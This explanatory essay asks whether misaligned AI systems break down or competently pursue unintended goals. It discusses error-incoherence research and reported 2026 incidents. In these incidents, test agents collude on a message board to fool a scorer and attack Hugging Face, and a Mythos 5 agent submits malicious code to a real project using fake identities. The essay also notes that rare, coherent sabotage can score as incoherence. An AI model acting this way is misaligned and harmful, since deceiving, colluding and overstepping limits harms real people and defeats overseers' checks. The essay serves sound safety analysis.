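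A commenter on Taylor's argument suggested, half as a joke, a way in which a capable AI might break down later on. He expected subsystems to outdo the top level because they would be much faster at improving AI algorithms, and he thought the result would be a pile of hacks with no simple description. Without good reasoning at the top, such a system might eventually "hack itself to death." Something like this began to happen to Carlini's compiler, where new features increasingly broke old ones. But a system that keeps each change only if it passes a test can avoid the worst of it, and the tests need not detect a wrong goal. (A capable system's errors might also be incoherent instead of serving any goal, which researchers have since tried to measure.)

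Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, made a more ambitious argument for breakdown in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to an imagined AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore thought no such AI could be dangerously intelligent. It would know that its reasoning was fallible, and its programmers would be telling it the plan was a mistake, yet it would have to treat its own conclusion as beyond question. He predicted that a system with this contradiction would "promptly blow a logical fuse" or redesign itself to remove the contradiction.

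In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore added that an AI willing to ignore overwhelming evidence about the drip would have ignored evidence on other occasions too. He argued that it would have made bad mistakes since its "childhood" and could never have become superintelligent.

This is a good argument against an AI with false beliefs, since false beliefs get in the way of almost everything, but it is much weaker against an AI with the wrong goal. As one reader replied, an AI programmed to maximise some quantity may know that its programmers meant something else and still have no reason to switch. Similarly, people can know that sex evolved for reproduction and still use contraception without breaking down.

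Loosemore answered that competent designers would include code to check the AI's plans against their intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already objected that an AI ordered to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would rewire them before checking whether they approved. It would not do so if the check came before every action and covered every plan. But then the AI would be safe because the check is reliable, and the contradiction inside it would not contribute to that safety.

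### What is left after the failures

Soares's view that most flawed designs simply fail is consistent with his fear of catastrophe, because developers throw away designs that fail. Suppose, as an illustration, that developers try 100 flawed designs, of which 80 break down visibly, 15 do roughly what the developers intended, and 5 pursue something else but pass every test.

| | All 100 designs | The 20 that pass |
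|---|---|---|
| Visible breakdown | 80% | 0% |
| Approximate success | 15% | 75% |
| Competent misdirection | 5% | 25% |

Only one design in twenty is misdirected, but among the designs that anybody would use, the share is one in four. Adding more failures doesn't change the second column. If 980 designs out of 1,000 broke down and the other 20 were the same as before, a design that passed would still have a 25% chance of being misdirected.

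Better tests would reduce the share of misdirected systems. If a new test caught half of the misdirected designs and none of the good ones, that share would fall from 25% to about 14%. A test that caught nine in ten would bring it down to about 3%. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose objection Rice and Manheim include in their survey, argues that people competent enough to build advanced AI would also be competent enough to test it. They surely will test it, but his objection is only a partial answer because the result depends on how many misdirected systems pass their tests.

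Developers also try to repair an expensive model that fails instead of discarding it. Suppose they patch all 80 broken designs until they pass, and half of the patches fix the underlying fault while the other half only hide it. They then have 55 good designs and 45 misdirected ones, so the misdirected share is 45%. MIRI's researchers expected many patches to only hide the fault, because fixing one symptom of a wrong objective leaves the objective in place.

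None of this shows which outcome is most likely among systems that work, because that depends on the numbers 15 and 5, which are invented. With 19 good designs and 1 misdirected one, only 5% of the designs left after testing would be misdirected. The calculation does show why evidence that bad designs usually fail is little reassurance about the ones that don't.

Soares made the same point in reply to Taylor. He said he would have been less worried "by a decent margin" if he had thought that people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable AI, because then all the poorly understood designs would have failed. He expected some of them to become highly capable, and he was right. His fears have grown since. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published a book arguing that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

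### Is close enough good enough?

Christiano thought that an AI could have a poor grasp of what people want and still turn out well. He argued that even a very vague understanding of humans is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured good-enough behaviour as a huge crater with the right behaviour at the bottom. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will do things like asking its users what they want and not manipulating them, which will gradually bring it closer to the right behaviour.

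Christiano needed an argument like this because of how he hoped to build powerful AI. A person might spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI could then spend an hour on a harder task and train a faster successor, and so on. If every generation added a small error and nothing corrected it, the errors would accumulate. One of Dewey's readers gave this as a reason to doubt the approach.

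The crater is a form of error correction. In an invented example, each generation adds one unit of error, and the edge of the crater is five units from the centre. Without correction, the sixth generation is outside. If each generation first halves the error it inherits, by asking people what they want, then the error after one more generation is

new error = (old error / 2) + 1

This goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and never passes 2, however many generations follow. But the correction works only inside the crater. An AI that started outside it and cared about something else would have no reason to train a successor that cared more about people.

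The crater argument addresses the worry that an AI will understand people imperfectly, but not whether it will care about what it understands. A misdirected AI might have an excellent model of its users and use it to keep them satisfied until it no longer had to. Christiano himself had earlier put the chance that his approach could work at "something like 50-50," and described MIRI's position as "obviously not." In 2019 he described two ways in which things might go badly wrong even if the AI works well. Society might gradually hand over control to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, or training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves.

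Dewey found Christiano's general direction more promising than MIRI's. He wanted developers to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, instead of rewarding it only for results. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The AI could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with a person before acting. Even if MIRI's research reached maturity, he gave it about a 10% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI, partly because he thought learning from people would probably make it unnecessary.

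His readers raised some serious difficulties. One suggested that people may be fairly safe because they think slowly and have little power, rather than because their way of reasoning is safe. If so, an AI that reasoned like a person but a million times faster would lack that protection. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, warned that Christiano's ideas might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with them. Christiano replied that his ideas were also more concrete and so easier to criticise. Dewey acknowledged that his arguments were loose and that very little work had been done.

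In a newer version of the good-enough argument, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI need not share human values or even think in human concepts. Its motives only need to make it reliably reject the chances it actually gets to go rogue, for example by escaping its developers' control. This is a weaker requirement than having human values as a whole, and it would allow an AI to be odd in many harmless ways. But the motives would still need to hold up in situations that nobody tested, and a more capable AI will face more of those.

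### Thousands of weak constraints

Loosemore proposed spreading an AI's goal across many weak constraints instead of stating it once. In what he called a swarm relaxation system, a very large number of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many of these constraints as possible. People recognise a face in a similar way, from many small clues that together support one interpretation. If an AI's motives worked like this, "make people happy" would be connected to consent, harm, deception and thousands of other ideas, and the plan for a dopamine drip would conflict with most of them. No single wrong constraint could cause a disaster. As evidence that the design works, he cited human beings, of whom there were already about seven billion.

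This depends on whether the constraints fail independently. As with voting, adding more of them does not help against an error that most of them share. When Taylor and Loosemore discussed the essay in 2015, she doubted that the errors in different constraints would be uncorrelated. He maintained that they would be extremely independent, but also said that no mathematical guarantee was possible. The experiments on voting favour Taylor's view, because separately written programs and separately trained models made the same mistakes.

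Another reader offered the market economy as an example of the kind of system Loosemore described. Billions of people each contribute their own constraints, and prices adjust to reflect them. Markets have no central goal statement that could be wrong, and they are often very good at producing what people will pay for, but they are not reliably friendly.

Loosemore predicted how AI would develop better than many of the people he criticised. Language models are neural networks with billions of simple elements, not the rigid logical machines that he thought would destroy themselves. As he predicted, they also usually understand what people mean by a request. He expected such systems to be "inherently stable" too, but that has not proved true, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were networks of this kind.

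### Services without a single agent

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether powerful AI had to be an agent. He proposed that general intelligence could consist of many separate services, each with a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits. One service would develop new services, so together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could. People would choose the goals, and no component would have long-term plans for the world.

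Like Shah's remark about writing posts, the idea relies on tasks that end. It also fits part of what has happened since, as AI takes over more and more of the separate tasks that make up AI research. But Taylor had already identified the main problem with relying on limited tools. People would have to do the long-range planning themselves, which takes a lot of labour, and an AI could eventually do it better. Anyone who handed over the planning would have an advantage over those who didn't. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long projects, which suggests that the pressure to hand over planning is real.

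A collection of services could also pursue a goal that none of its components has. One of Taylor's readers pointed out that the first decisive act might come from people and AI systems whose joint work amounts to planning, although no single member does all of it. The same argument would then apply to the whole collection, and its top level would be whatever the people inside it understand.

In 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that human-level general ability might first appear in a group of less capable agents with complementary skills, which they called a "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Nobody would have designed the group as a whole, and testing each agent on its own might not reveal what the group could do. They proposed that agents deal with one another in controlled markets, with rules for transactions, auditable records, reputations that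 agents can lose, and human oversight.

Most of these measures are built-in correction. They should work best against an agent that cheats its trading partners, because the partners have a reason to complain. They would do less to stop an agreement that suits every agent in the market but harms people outside it. Someone would have to watch for such an agreement and understand the group's behaviour well enough to recognise it.

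## When capable AI systems go wrong, do they fall apart or pursue something unintended?

In 2017 Taylor and Cotton-Barratt had to debate this question using examples like AlphaGo, because no AI could yet carry out long projects. Researchers can now give a capable model the same task dozens of times and compare its failures. A hidden goal is a possible explanation if the model keeps failing in the same way, but an unlikely one if it fails differently each time.

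Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Hot Mess of AI*, as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. The title refers to co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's theory that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. If that is true of AI, its failures should resemble industrial accidents. The paper's example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down.

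### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both are always off by 3, so both have an average squared error of 9. But the first model's error is all bias, because its average answer is wrong, while the second's is all variance, because its answers scatter around an average that is right. In general,

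error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

This is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective and variance with the hot mess.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems graded by automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one question about disconnection almost every time. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

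On all these tasks, the models' failures were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

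This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An attempt may instead run long because it has already gone off course.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in both cases, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions.

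In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues suggest that, without correction, variance builds up over any series of steps, as it did in von Neumann's uncorrected memory cell.

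### What the percentage hides

A high share of variance can accompany very good performance. Take two invented models:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 80% |

Model B makes a quarter as much error as Model A and has less than half the variance, so it is less erratic in absolute terms. It is more "incoherent" only because its bias fell even more than its variance, which raised variance's share of the error. A system like Model B may well be an approximate success, so high error-incoherence does not necessarily mean breakdown.

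Model B's errors are also easier to fix. Averaging eight independent answers would divide its variance by eight, to 0.01, and leave its bias unchanged, so total error would drop from 0.10 to 0.03. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern with o4-mini, using groups of up to 32 answers. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

A more serious problem is that the measure compares whole attempts with one another, and does not examine how well the steps within an attempt fit together. Suppose an agent sabotages its task with probability p and otherwise behaves perfectly. Score sabotage as 1 and good behaviour as 0, which is what the designers want. The average squared error is then p, the squared bias is p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so

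error-incoherence = 1 − p

An agent that carries out a careful plan of sabotage in one run out of ten would score 90% for incoherence, while one that does so in nine runs out of ten would score only 10%, even though the sabotage itself is coherent in both cases. Competent pursuit of an unintended goal therefore looks like incoherence on this measure when it is rare.

The software tasks in the study use a measure of this kind, because each automatic test either passes or fails. The share of variance therefore tends to rise as failures become rarer, whatever causes them. This can't explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts, because both halves had similar scores, which is a good reason to take that finding seriously. Hägele and colleagues call the link between long tasks and inconsistent errors their most robust result.

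Bias also doesn't have to come from a wrong goal. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment that overlooked the 180-degree case made the same mistake every time. That would count as pure bias, but nobody would say those programs were pursuing a goal.

The study also leaves out badly specified training objectives, one of the main ways an AI might learn the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other between that objective and what the designers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, this gap would come to dominate as models improve, because better training would shrink the other sources of error. They conclude that research on reward hacking, where a model scores well by means its designers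 did not intend, has become relatively more important.

The study is good evidence that models from 2025 often failed inconsistently on hard questions with known answers. It is much weaker evidence about agents that can choose their own methods. Two incidents in July 2026 are more informative about such agents.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

That month OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

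The trouble started with tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw. Agents given one of these tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal software store they all used. One agent left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

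The agents soon worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not obtained through the assigned flaw. Most of their later activity was an attempt to fool this scorer. Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues there about how the scorer worked.

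As METR understands it, the agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents were nevertheless well organised. One took over the research of the agent that had started the message board, and for a time sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this one. The agents developed signals for claiming a job, vetoing a plan and telling others to stop. Some persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the rest information.

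This is hard to describe as random error. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. One agent refused and called the activity malicious in its reasoning, which readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* discussed on the forum LessWrong.

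OpenAI had not put any of these agents in charge of the others, but the agents produced their own coordinators, which had some meta-level control because they could redirect or stop other agents' work. Designers who leave out a controller may therefore get one anyway, working toward an aim they did not choose. Asking what happens "without meta-level control" tends to obscure this possibility.

The episode was also disorderly at times. Some agents crashed while testing their own tools, and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. The leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be running the programs in its own test, and METR could not determine whether the coordinator had any good reason to think so. By July 13, the end of the period METR studied, the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. METR could not tell how much of their coordination had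 helped them and how much had distracted them.

Still, the incident fits competent pursuit of an unintended goal better than it fits falling apart. A group can be wrong about how to reach a goal and still pursue it persistently. The agents' false belief about the scorer wasted their effort but made them no less dangerous to Hugging Face.

METR's account has limits. There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. These analysing agents may have shared blind spots with the agents in the attack, about 5% of which ran on the same model. They often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

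OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. One LessWrong reader objected to these terms and argued that investigators should have the same access and editorial independence as official accident investigators.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

The second incident took place in Britain about two weeks later. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* reports that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

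In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. Instead, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier messages and considered starting again under a new name. A human reviewer rejected the code.

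This is a long series of actions that all serve one plan. But a single transcript can't show whether the model would do the same thing again, so AISI and Anthropic both replayed the situation.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Editing the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that an attack would do harm, but attacked anyway in replays where it was free to continue.

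Mythos 5 tended to justify the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never argued that a simulated target was real. A model that was merely confused should have made both mistakes. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning" because the conclusions consistently favoured carrying on.

An error that always points the same way is bias in the hot mess study's terms, but that does not explain where the bias came from. If most of the targets in its training were simulated, Mythos 5 may have learned to assume that targets are fake. That assumption should have weakened when the researchers stated that the target was real, yet the attacks continued at the same rate.

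Anthropic's replays also gave a consistent result. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from a particular point in the original transcript. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs.

By the formula above, Mythos 5's error-incoherence in these replays would be 17%, while a model that attacked 13% of the time would score 87%. The second model is clearly safer, but its attacks may be just as well planned.

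The 83% comes from replays that started from a point in a run that had already ended in an attack. It shows that the attack was not a fluke once Mythos 5 had reached that point, but it doesn't measure how often the model attacks people in general. Most of AISI's 122 original runs involved no action against a real target.

### Were the goals random?

In both incidents, the agents pursued aims close to the ones they were assigned but ignored limits on how they could pursue them. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass their test, and AISI's agent was trying to get the information it was instructed to find. Neither incident resembled Taylor's example of an AI that secretly wants to collect stamps.

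This fits a distorted training objective much better than a random goal. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and an agent can learn to value completing a task more than following the restrictions that came with it. The teams in the news-recommender experiment went wrong in much the same way.

An aim close to the intended one may still be dangerous. Knowing that the agent was only trying to finish a test would not have helped the maintainer of the open-source project. But developers have a better chance of correcting a distortion they can observe in ordinary tasks than a hidden goal that appears only when the stakes are high. These incidents can't show whether such hidden goals also exist, because an agent that had one might have behaved perfectly in both tests.

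### Training or architecture?

All seven models in AISI's test worked as agents on the same kind of task, with no overseer inside the system. Judging by Shivam's figures, five of them took no action against real targets, so that arrangement alone can't explain why some models showed misdirection and others didn't.

The reason the models differ is less clear. A weak model may stay within the rules only because it lacks the ability to break them. Anthropic's replays reduce this problem because they start just before the attack, when much of the difficult work is over. The spread from 0% to 83% therefore suggests that the models differ in their tendencies, which developers shape through training. However, if the other models had to continue from Mythos 5's transcript, they may have been less likely to carry on with a plan that was not their own.

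Newer and more capable models are not consistently better or worse. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. The Indian Express reported that Mythos 5 also showed motivated reasoning more often than less capable Anthropic models. But Mythos 5.2 reached outside its sandbox far less often in Anthropic's tests than Mythos 5 did. Even if suspicion of being tested explains part of that improvement, such a large change within one model family suggests that this behaviour is not a fixed property of language models.

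Milder forms of the behaviour seem to be common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats appears to have solved a difficult problem when it has actually exploited a weakness in the test.

### How much did the tests provoke?

Both incidents happened under unusual conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyberattacks for its test. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in AISI's set-up started attacking real targets.

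That is a fair comment on AISI's precautions, but internet access and missing filters explain only why the agents were able to attack, and the other models in the test had the same opportunity. Anthropic said its own monitoring would have flagged the behaviour immediately. If so, the incident shows what the model tended to do without outside controls, and an ordinary user of the product would be better protected.

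AISI had set up its tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and it said this "pushed" the models towards more transgressive methods, Cyber Daily reports. Many of OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks. Agents with a workable way to reach the answer would have had less reason to look for another.

These incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave on ordinary work, but better evidence of what they do when they can't complete a task in the intended way. A simpler program would have stopped with an error message, and the developers would have noticed and fixed the task. The agents kept all their abilities and looked for another way. A visible breakdown would have been better here, but the agents' greater capability made it less likely.

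Impossible tasks also arise outside badly designed tests, because people ask for things that can't be done and software that an agent depends on stops working. An agent that handles a million tasks will meet many impossible ones even if they are a small fraction of the total. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Many users would probably also assume that the instruction was unnecessary.

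### Low risk, but for which reason?

Developers also have to judge what this means for the risk of catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's second risk report, covering February to July 2026, considered three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

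METR reviewed the misalignment part of that report in October. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the rating right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. The risk that a model causes a catastrophe is roughly the chance that it tries to cause one, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If, for illustration, the first chance is 5% and the second is 0.1%, the risk is 0.005%. If a later model is just as likely to try but has a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.5%, a hundred times higher, although its aims are no worse.

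METR's conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the models behave as intended. A model with limited abilities can be low-risk whether it is well aligned, erratic or pursuing an unintended goal that no one has noticed. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If a review would probably rate the risk as low whether or not the models were aligned, the rating should barely change anyone's opinion of their aims.

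Limited capability is also the protection disappearing fastest. METR estimates that the length of software tasks agents can complete is doubling every few months. To keep the risk constant in the illustration, developers would have to make a catastrophic attempt a hundred times less likely by the time the later model arrived, and they would need tests that could show they had done so.
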